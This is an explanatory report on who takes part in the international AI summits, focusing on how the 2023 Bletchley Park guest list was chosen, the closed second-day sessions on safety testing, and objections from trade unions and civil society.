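# Who takes part in international AI summits: closed formats, civil society and countries outside the G20

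## What the AI summits are and why attendance matters

The AI summits are international meetings on how governments and companies should manage artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. Presidents, prime ministers and other ministers attend, along with academics, officials of international organisations, executives of the companies that build the largest AI models, and people from charities, rights groups and other non-profits.

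The AI summits are not based on a treaty. For the yearly climate conferences, governments first signed a United Nations convention, and its secretariat then organised the meetings. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the AI summits, by contrast, began without an institution to run them. When they wrote, shortly before the Paris summit, the series had no membership rules or permanent staff, and each host government decided anew whom to invite and what to discuss.

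### What a summit can produce

The most visible product of a summit is its declaration, a text of a few pages that governments endorse. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Its main subject is "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", plus some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. This definition moves with the technology, so a model at the frontier in 2023 no longer qualifies. The governments recognised that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to study the risks together and meet again in 2024. They used verbs such as "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and took on no legal duties.

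Officials treat the later declarations the same way. Before the Paris summit, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classed the Paris text as a "non-binding instrument", and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi text as a set of voluntary principles. A government that endorses such a text and then ignores it may be embarrassed, but it breaks no law and no court can make it comply.

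Companies also make pledges at the summits. In Seoul, sixteen of them, including Google, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which a policy archive reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, to set out the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate".

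At Bletchley Park, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, was to run the tests. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relays a report by the news outlet Politico that three of the four had still not given the institute the agreed access in late April 2024, about six months after the summit. This report is second-hand, and the companies may have complied later. Nothing agreed at the summit gave the British government the legal power to make the companies provide access sooner.

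A summit can also commission research. The countries at Bletchley Park backed a report on the state of the science of AI safety, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that a British ministry chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and a second full edition came out before the one in New Delhi. Hosts also use summits to make their own announcements. At Bletchley Park, the UK presented its new AI Safety Institute. With Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, it also presented an £80 million programme for AI in Africa.

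Although none of this is binding, governments and charities have reason to mind being left out, partly because the meetings lead to further work. The expert panel that advises Bengio's writing group was to consist of representatives of the participating countries, so an invitation to a two-day meeting also gave a country a say in a scientific report that took more than a year. In Seoul, ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on proposals for the level at which risks from frontier AI become severe, and to have them ready for the Paris summit.

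Later rules can also draw on voluntary texts from the summits. Velasco and colleagues write that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies a binding law, built on summit commitments. This is a good example, although their overall account of what the series has achieved is likely to be fairly favourable. Bengio is one of the thirty authors, two others work at Google DeepMind, and organisers of the earlier summits came to the workshop behind the paper.

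### The summits in order

| Date | Place | Host | Official name | Declared theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Safe development of frontier AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul and online | South Korea and the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust; global governance |
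| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | AI Impact Summit | People, planet and progress |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | Bridging Innovation and Trust |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

The summits' subject has widened over time. The first host focused on the most capable models and their dangers. The two governments behind the second summit put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) presents that summit as building on Bletchley Park. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes for the third, with safety included under "trust in AI". India chose as its motto a Sanskrit phrase that a draft of the declaration translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". After two summits and the plans for a third, Velasco and colleagues had already observed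 that each host's national priorities largely set the focus. A change of subject also changes who has a claim to attend, since a meeting on biological weapons and runaway models calls for different guests from a meeting on jobs, culture and energy.

*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the summit's dates and theme. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would be the venue. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that he also named the United Arab Emirates there as the host for 2028. According to an Emirati state news agency report in Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), the Emirates will co-chair the Geneva meeting, but BAKOM's August 2026 announcement does not mention a co-chair.

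### Four levels of participation

Taking part in a summit can mean anything from attending and observing to negotiating and endorsing the final agreement, a range that Velasco and colleagues describe as a country's "level of involvement". It helps to divide that range into four levels and apply them to companies and non-profit groups as well as countries.

The British government counted about 150 representatives of governments, industry, academia and civil society at Bletchley Park. Only the governments signed the declaration. Attending gave universities and charities a useful chance to hear the discussion, join a roundtable and meet ministers, but no formal say in the outcome.

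Speakers at an AI summit can put a point on the record in front of heads of government, who then decide whether to act on it. At the Seoul summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that AI systems were going into use with little oversight or accountability, China Daily reported. The leaders and ministers then adopted their texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The United Nations is not among the signatories.

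The agenda takes shape months before anyone arrives. The UK published five objectives for the Bletchley summit on 4 September 2023, eight weeks ahead, and the sessions followed them. France spread the work more widely. Its foreign ministry describes a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, and contact groups that involved more than 800 people from companies, research and non-governmental organisations from the summer of 2024. The figure of 800 doesn't measure how far their advice altered the programme.

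**Drafting or endorsing the text.** The negotiation of the Paris statement is unusually well documented in the records of the Council of the European Union. The European Commission presented drafts to member states' delegates on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. On 4 February, six days before the summit opened, it submitted a final version revised in response. Member states could thus work on the wording before the summit.

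Endorsing a declaration is a separate act and may come much later. New Zealand was not represented at the Bletchley summit but joined its declaration almost a year later, on 23 October 2024, accepting a text that others had written. Governments can also withhold their endorsement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed in Paris.

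As the New Zealand case shows, participants do not have to go through the levels in order. The levels are also why attendance figures need careful handling. The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens by mentioning participants from "over 100 countries" and ends with a list of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Both numbers are correct, so someone could cite the first to show that the summit was inclusive or the second to show that it was divided.

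### The terms for who is in the room

In a *multilateral* process, only governments negotiate and decide. In a *multistakeholder* process, governments, companies, researchers and civil society all take part, each with a recognised role. The AI summits mix the two. Their sessions are multistakeholder, and in the Seoul Declaration leaders affirmed the importance of collaboration among "governments, the private sector, academia, and civil society". The summit declarations are multilateral, since only governments and bodies of governments endorse them.

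People disagree about how large a role the other groups must have before a process counts as multistakeholder. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for a coalition of about forty countries, called for "genuinely" multistakeholder processes, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). His wording implies that some processes described as multistakeholder are not.

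*Civil society* means organised groups that are neither government nor business, such as rights organisations, charities and trade unions. Official usage is looser. The Seoul leaders listed academia and civil society separately, whereas the French foreign ministry, describing the Paris summit, counted researchers and artists alongside non-governmental organisations as "members of civil society". A host that reports a large civil society presence may therefore be counting mostly professors. Their interests and expertise can be very different from those of a trade union whose members expect to lose work to AI, or of a group representing people refused a benefit by a faulty system.

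The *G20* is a group of 19 large economies together with the European Union and, since September 2023, the African Union. A country is "outside the G20" if it has no seat of its own, even if a regional body represents it, as is the case for Kenya and Ireland. The *Global South* is a looser term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, and some writers prefer "Global Majority". The Global South only partly overlaps with the group of countries outside the G20. India, Brazil and Indonesia belong to both the Global South and the G20, while Switzerland and New Zealand are rich countries outside the G20. A summit can therefore invite several governments from the Global South and still have almost nobody from the world's poorest countries.

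### Two standards for judging participation

Arguments about the guest lists appeal to two different standards. The first is whether the people whom AI affects have a fair say. Velasco and colleagues use "legitimacy" for something close to this, a widely shared view that a meeting is fair, representative and entitled to take decisions. Applying the standard means settling who is affected and what counts as a say. The governments themselves have answered the first question broadly. The Seoul leaders recognised that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI", and participants at Bletchley Park raised the position of developing countries, which may lack the means to build AI systems but will still feel the effects of their use. The four levels matter for the second question, because helping to draft a text is a much greater degree of participation than sitting in the audience.

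The second standard is whether the meeting achieves anything. Velasco and colleagues see a "core tension" between the two standards, because they expect a large and varied group to find agreement harder. Achievement can mean that the participants agreed on a text, which is easiest to check, or that they then did what they had promised, which takes longer to find out, as the delay over model testing illustrates.

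The hardest thing to establish is that companies would not have acted anyway, without a summit. Seven leading developers, including Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, published their AI safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit began. The approaching summit may well have prompted them to publish, or at least determined the date. Some of the companies might have published similar policies that winter without it, but we cannot tell which ones from the timing alone.

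## How the 2023 guest list was chosen

The British government announced the Bletchley Park summit in June 2023, less than five months before it took place, and had to decide in that time whom to invite. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, appointed two representatives to prepare the summit. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in new technology businesses, and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Jonathan Black was a civil servant on leave at the Blavatnik School of Government in Oxford. They worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under its secretary of state, Michelle Donelan.

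Six days after the summit, Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official from the department, answered questions from MPs. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the fullest account of the selection from people who took part in it. Clifford told the MPs that he had joined the department only ten weeks earlier, around the end of August. Some invitations went out almost at once. By 7 September the government had invited six of the European Union's 27 member states: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. This is according to *AI Safety Summit attendees* by the British technology news site UKTN, which relays a report by another outlet, Sifted. The same six were the only EU member states on the final list.

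### A summit on frontier AI only

The summit's subject was the first limit on who was invited. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave priority to two kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. It acknowledged wider harms, including misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but said these were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home.

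There was a reasonable case for this. Clifford told the MPs that developers would release models in 2024 that had cost ten to a hundred times as much as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. No other international meeting was mainly about that problem. Several international bodies and initiatives were already working on the other harms, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

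The choice of subject also determined who had an obvious reason to be invited. A trade union would have come to talk about mass automation, which officials defined as software doing people's tasks faster and more cheaply. Officials had just assigned that subject to other forums, which have their own rules about who can take part. The G7 consists of seven rich countries and the European Union, so a Kenyan or Indonesian official could not simply raise automation there.

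In practice, the summit covered wider harms than its stated scope suggested. One of the eight roundtables on the first day dealt with the effects of frontier AI on society, including elections, crime and inequality. Clifford told the MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk, and described a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. The roundtable's participants went further, concluding that existing frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). But they had come to a summit that the government had presented for weeks as a meeting about misuse and loss of control.

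### About 100 places

The second limit was the number of guests, which the government's introduction put at "around 100 participants", saying the discussion had to be small and focused. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reports that Clifford wrote on the social network X that Bletchley Park is a small venue and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, far smaller than the United Nations climate conferences. He added that this meant "very tough decisions about invitations". Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI policy, told UKTN that the lack of space was a "downside" of the site but had forced the organisers to be disciplined about both attendance and agenda.

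Lack of space is the weaker of the two reasons. The government chose Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, and could have avoided the problem by choosing a larger building. The limit was also less firm than it sounded, since the government later counted approximately 150 representatives, 50% more than it had planned for. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, writes of "just over one hundred people" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The two figures may cover different days or different kinds of guest.

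The argument that a small summit keeps discussion focused holds up better. On the first day, guests split into four roundtables at a time. If all 150 took part and divided evenly, each table had nearly forty people, and each person could have spoken for about a minute and a half in an hour. With 500 guests, the organisers would have needed either many more tables or lectures instead of discussions. Keeping the numbers small does make conversation easier, but it doesn't help decide whom to invite.

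Clifford planned a rough split between cabinet ministers, chief executives of frontier companies, academics and "representatives of international civil society", according to the trade news site Tech Monitor. An equal split would have given companies a quarter of the places, and academics and civil society half between them. Many start-ups and investors also wanted to come. Clifford, who made his living from start-ups, turned them down because the summit was about frontier risk and the companies attending should therefore be those with the most powerful models.

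He also denied that this would let the big developers "pull up the drawbridge". The aim was to scrutinise the companies that might build dangerous systems, and he repeated to the MPs that anyone building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny. That is a fair reason for having the companies there, but a chief executive who spends two days answering a minister's questions can also influence the minister, and a small meeting has fewer people who might contradict the executive. Martin, who broadly favoured the summit, listed capture of the regulators by the existing technology giants as one of the three main challenges it left open.

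### Who decided, and by what criteria

The host government chose the guests. It published descriptions of who would be invited, but no criteria that an organisation could have used to check whether it qualified. In the introduction, it promised a select group from government, research, business and civil society who had "already done thinking in this area". That description would cover several thousand people, and it favours those who had the money and staff to start early.

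The department's description of the participants also changed. In July 2023 the Labour MP Darren Jones asked what consultation it had held with civil society about the summit. The department replied, in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the summit would bring together key countries, leading technology companies and researchers, and did not mention civil society among the participants. After choosing Bletchley Park as the venue, it told Parliament that it looked forward to welcoming civil society representatives too.

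When MPs asked about groups that felt left out, Mian replied that the press had exaggerated the split between organisations concerned with present harms and those concerned with catastrophe. He later called the guest list a "judgment" about which countries, civil society organisations, academics and companies should take part. Some judgment was unavoidable with so few places. The list included ARIA, which Clifford chaired, and the Blavatnik School, where Black held his fellowship. A research funder and a school of government are plausible guests under almost any criteria, but there were no written criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether guests had been chosen on merit or for convenience.

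After the summit, Clifford explained one part of the selection to the MPs. The organisers invited nine developers for the second day. Seven were the companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that year, which comes close to a selection criterion, though one set by another government. They added Mistral, a young French company, because it had raised a lot of money and represented open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The ninth was Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford gave no reason for inviting it except a joke about its "little-known" owner.

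Among the countries, only China's invitation caused much public argument. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, wrote to ask him to reconsider it and work with allies instead. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, quotes Sunak's answer that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Camrose made the same argument, saying he would have been more worried if the second-largest AI power had stayed away. AI capability can explain why the United States and China were invited, but not why Rwanda was invited and Argentina was not, or why Ireland was and Sweden was not. The government may have had good diplomatic reasons for these choices, but it didn't publish them.

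The UK government also decided whether to invite the devolved governments. On the summit's opening day, Villegas (2023) reported in *Richard Lochhead ‘deeply disappointed’ after Scottish Government is left out of AI* that the devolved nations would not take part and that Scotland's innovation minister had written to Donelan to complain.

### The list of 31 October

The attendee page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) is dated 31 October, the day before the summit opened, so anyone who wanted to object to an omission had only hours to do so. About nine days before the summit, UKTN was still compiling the list from leaks and company statements. It expected the list to include South Africa, but the final version does not. The page has 120 entries under four headings, which do not include the UK government, the summit's host.

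| Heading | Entries | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | 33% |
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | 23% |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 6% |

Industry made up a third of the organisations on the list, though Clifford had planned for about a quarter. Academia and civil society together made up well under half. Counting people instead might give different shares, since a government may have sent several people and a university only one.

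UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that 20 of the 40 industry entries had their headquarters in the United States. It counted 34 technology companies among the 40 and classed 18 of these as larger established firms. The other 16 were start-ups or growing companies, mostly older and bigger ones such as the British firm Faculty, founded in 2014. Clifford's rule about the most powerful models was not strict. The list included the defence technology company Helsing, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the chip designer Graphcore, none of which was building a rival to GPT-4.

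The heading "academia and civil society" covers a mixed group. At least 17 of its 46 entries are universities or parts of universities, with Oxford appearing three times and Stanford twice. Roughly three quarters of the 46 are American or British. Some are neither academic nor civil society in the usual sense. ARIA is a British public agency, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is a body of the African Union, and Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, a company listed separately under industry. A few entries under industry, such as the non-profit research group EleutherAI, could equally have been listed under this heading.

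The list supports Mian on one point. It includes groups known for their work on discrimination and corporate power, such as the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It also includes groups that worry mainly about catastrophe, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety.

Nearly all the non-profits on the list are research institutes, think tanks, funders or specialist groups on technology policy. The list includes no trade union, consumer association or patients' group, no organisation of teachers, artists or disabled people, and none of the large general human rights organisations. It does include industry associations, namely techUK, which represents British technology companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Unions and other groups protested against their exclusion in open letters. The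 academics may well have included specialists on AI and work, but they would not have been accountable to members as a union is.

Very few non-state bodies came from the Global South. Outside China there were only two, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina and Rise Networks, a Nigerian organisation listed under industry. The African Commission was also on the list, but governments created it. Four Chinese organisations were included: the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state institution. The governments of India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines were invited, but no university, company or civic group from those countries was, so nobody else from home was there to challenge what their ministers said about how AI affected them.

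The list is limited evidence of who attended because it records only who had confirmed beforehand. New Zealand confirmed but was not represented. Velasco and colleagues record that Chile, which is not on the list, took part on the first day and signed the declaration. The list also does not give the number of people behind each entry. Including the UK, there were 121 governments and organisations. If each sent someone and the official figure of 150 people covers them all, at most about thirty can have sent more than one person. Most non-state groups probably had a single representative, who could attend only one roundtable at a time.

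In November 2023, an MP asked the government to publish both the invitation list and the attendance list. The minister Saqib Bhatti pointed to the existing list of organisations and released no list of invitations (UK Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Without one, it is impossible to tell which absent organisations were not invited and which declined. In January 2024, almost three months after the summit, an MP asked Bhatti for the names of the people who had attended. He cited data protection rules and promised a more detailed list "in due course" (UK Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024).

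### Day one: eight roundtables

The first day, 1 November, was open to all invited guests. According to the programme page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it began with a plenary at which Donelan and representatives of leading AI nations spoke. One of them was Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* that his delegation called for more representation of developing countries in AI governance.

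The guests then split into two rounds of four roundtables, with ministers, company staff, academics and campaigners sitting together. The first round covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects on society. The second covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The sessions in each round seem to have run at the same time, so a guest could probably attend only two of the eight.

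The chair of each roundtable had more influence than its other members, because the government prepared the published summary with the chair. Four of the eight chairs held government posts: ministers from Canada, Singapore and the UK, and the British government's chief scientific adviser. The other four were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and non-profit groups together, and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. People outside government therefore had a larger role than the phrase "closed format" might suggest, though no one from a company chaired a session.

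The summaries do not name speakers, so readers cannot tell who argued for what or who stayed silent. But they show that some participants thought the guest list was too narrow. The scientists' roundtable called for "geographical and linguistic inclusion" and said the public had to be heard. The roundtable on society wanted governments to involve a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people, in decisions about how they use AI.

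### Day two: two rooms

The third limit applied to people who were already guests. Clifford told the MPs that the second day had "a separate invite list". Two meetings ran in parallel that day. Sunak chaired one for a small group of governments and companies, and Donelan convened the other for ministers from all 28 countries. The first day's roundtables did not continue.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants in Sunak's session. The countries were the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US), Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The nine developers also took part, although the statement has ten company names because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately. Eighteen countries from the first day were absent, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and every other lower- or middle-income country at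 the summit. About thirty of the forty industry bodies were also absent.

It is unclear how many of the civil society participants went on to this meeting. According to the programme, "experts" would attend as well as governments and companies, and the UK government wrote in the chair's summary that civil society representatives were at the meeting with the leaders and developers. The testing statement lists none of them among the participants. They seem to have been present for the discussion without being party to the result.

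Each gathering produced its own text, and the differences between them matter more than the number of people at the summit as a whole.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | 28 countries and the European Union |
| Summaries of the first day's roundtables | 1 November | Nobody; the UK published them as chair |
| Support for a "State of the Science" report | 2 November | The countries represented at the summit |
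| Statement on safety testing | 2 November | Ten countries, the European Union and nine developers |

The testing statement placed the greatest demands on the companies because it covered government tests of their next models before and after release. The governments present also planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". India or Kenya, with millions of potential users, would therefore have to get this information through arrangements that others had made.

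Clifford defended the smaller group on two grounds. The first was jurisdiction, because Western AI companies did not serve customers in China and Chinese companies did not serve customers outside it, so the two sides had little to agree about. The second was that intrusive testing related to national security called for countries with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation". The first ground may explain China's absence, but it cannot explain India's or Brazil's, because Western companies sell their models there. The case for leaving those countries out therefore depends on the second ground. That ground is serious, because officials may be unwilling to discuss how a model could help with a biological attack in front of governments they do not share intelligence with. But it would not have prevented a separate discussion with the excluded countries about what they wanted from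 the tests.

Those countries' ministers were meanwhile in the other room, holding three roundtables, all chaired by British ministers, according to the summaries for 2 November in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). They discussed priorities for the next five years, disinformation before the many elections of 2024, the use of AI for health care, food supply and development, and the scientific report that Bengio was to lead. Clifford described this track as "country-only". The companies that controlled the models were in a different meeting that day, so the poorer countries discussed access to the benefits of AI without them.

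China's participation caused some confusion at the time. Wu was missing from the second day's public events and from the group photograph, and a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China. The next day, Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023) that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November, according to his ministry. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had already said that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of "like-minded countries".

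Clifford's account to the MPs resolves most of this. He said that Wu attended Donelan's meeting with the other ministers, and that China backed both the declaration and the scientific report. He also said that China had not rejected the testing statement, because the organisers had always planned to reach that agreement without China. Clifford had an interest in making the arrangement look orderly, but the programme of 16 October supports his main point. It already lists two parallel meetings, though not which countries would attend each one.

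When South Korea and the UK held the next summit in May 2024, they used the same invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *The AI Seoul Summit*.

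## Objections from civil society, trade unions and researchers

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Three British groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over the data and AI that affect them; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online. The TUC published the full text, which is about 300 words long and makes several complaints that need different evidence.

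### Who signed the letter

Much of the world's organised labour signed. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, the signatories included the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, its European counterpart, with 45 million, and the AFL-CIO, an American federation with 12.5 million. These totals overlap because national federations belong to the international ones. British unions such as Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists also signed, as did Amnesty International, Liberty and Consumers International. None of these organisations was on the attendee list.

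Some of the individuals had advised the government on AI. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government disbanded that board in September 2023.

The TUC described the signatories as more than 100 civil society organisations, but Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, counted organisations, experts and campaigners together. Fewer than 100 organisations may therefore have signed.

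### What they objected to

The signatories accurately called the summit "a closed door event". Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* notes that only invited people could attend and that journalists could not enter the roundtables, although the chairs described the discussions afterwards. This doesn't show whether the other complaints were right, because a private meeting can still have a varied guest list.

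The letter also said that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". Some of the comments that the coordinators issued with it were stronger. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that the government had excluded people who were experiencing harms, along with "other critical expert and activist voices". But two of the signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, were on the attendee list, which is dated a day after the letter. "Selective and limited" is a fair description of how the government treated civil society as a whole, but it is accurate to say that trade unions were excluded, because none were on the list.

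The government had more or less explained why on 26 October, four days before the letter. Baroness O'Grady, a former general secretary of the TUC, had asked whether it planned to invite the TUC and how it would make sure that workers' concerns were heard at the summit. In his answer, reproduced from the parliamentary record in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023), Viscount Camrose wrote that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights". He thanked the unions for their analysis and said he looked forward to hearing more from them after the summit, but did not say whether the TUC would be invited.

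Camrose had sounded more welcoming in June. Asked about including people who had experienced algorithmic harm, he told the UK Parliament that officials were exploring how to represent academia, civil society and others. When the Archbishop of York then asked whether the summit would be a gathering of business leaders, Camrose promised "a broad church", according to Church in Parliament's *Archbishop of York asks about role of civil societies* (2023). The final list included a few advocates for people harmed by algorithms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, but no organisation run by those people themselves, in the way that workers run a union.

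Critics complained that the companies building frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules for them. They often call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains enough influence over its regulators for the rules to serve its own interests. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* points out that the summit's official term, "frontier AI", echoes the name of the developers' Frontier Model Forum. This is weak evidence of corporate influence, since officials may just have found the term useful. Better evidence is that companies had a third of the entries on the attendee list and that nine developers sat with heads of government on the second day. This shows how much access the companies had, but it doesn't show that they chose the summit's subject.

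Finally, the signatories objected that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They listed harms that people already suffered: an algorithm firing someone, a lender profiling an applicant by identity or postcode, the police using discredited software to predict crime. These examples mostly involve simpler software than the models discussed at Bletchley Park, so such harms could continue even if governments thoroughly tested every new frontier model.

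The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not claim that those risks were imaginary. Some critics went further. Abeba Birhane, an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, spoke on 31 October at the AI and Society Forum in London, where the letter's coordinators were also speaking. She called the narrative of human extinction scientifically ungrounded and said that it helped developers evade responsibility.

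Ian Hogarth, who led the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, conceded on the summit's first day that nobody in the room knew for sure what harms the next models would bring. Sunak had already said that people need not lose sleep over existential risk "right now", but that governments should prepare because its consequences would be so serious. This is a reasonable argument for holding a summit on frontier AI. The critics' position depends on the further claim that attention to catastrophe would displace attention to everything else. They had some grounds for this worry, because Sunak had also said that the UK would not rush to regulate.

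### Objections from people in the room

The next criticism came from the summit's guests. On 1 November, the day before the summit ended, seven organisations and five named individuals issued a joint statement, *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which the Ada Lovelace Institute published on its website. Scientific American incorrectly attributed it to 11 organisations. The individuals included the sociologist Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the summit's roundtable on AI and society. All twelve signatories came from institutions on the attendee list, and together they accounted for about a quarter of its entries for academia and civil society.

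The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws on AI and to pass new ones. The new laws would require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, make someone liable when a system caused harm, and let regulators impose penalties. The government had just announced its AI Safety Institute, and the signatories said any such body should be independent of industry and should study AI where people use it as well as in laboratories. They also wanted governments to introduce basic protections without waiting for more research.

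One of the seven organisations was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Compulsory testing would appeal both to people worried about the present and to people worried about the future, and the centre's signature suggests that the dispute was not simply between these two groups. The signatories disagreed with the British government mainly over whether testing should be voluntary for companies.

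Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, had more access to the summit than any other critic whose words are on record. She attended both days, and on the second she spoke to government leaders and AI company executives, just after Sunak had announced the agreement on safety testing. Kak welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but said the companies' voluntary consensus would remain "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national rules. She asked whether the evaluators would have enough access, money and legal protection to be independent, and what would happen to the systems already on the market.

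*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023) is mainly about the concentration of power. Kak argued that the drive to build ever larger models increases demand for resources that only a few firms control, naming Nvidia for chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing. The last three were among the companies represented at the testing session. She also described herself as "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room today" and hoped that the summits in Korea and France would take place in "a very different room". So at least one civil society guest took part in the second day's restricted discussions and could speak bluntly there.

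Invited and excluded critics provide different evidence about the summit. The TUC could object to its own absence, but it could not know what was said at the roundtables. Kak and the communiqué's signatories had been invited and heard at least some of the discussions, so their complaint about the summit's focus rests on more than the published programme. The twelve signatories also lacked an uninvited group's obvious interest in calling the guest list too short. They still wrote that the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of civil society and that their own views were those of "a limited few".

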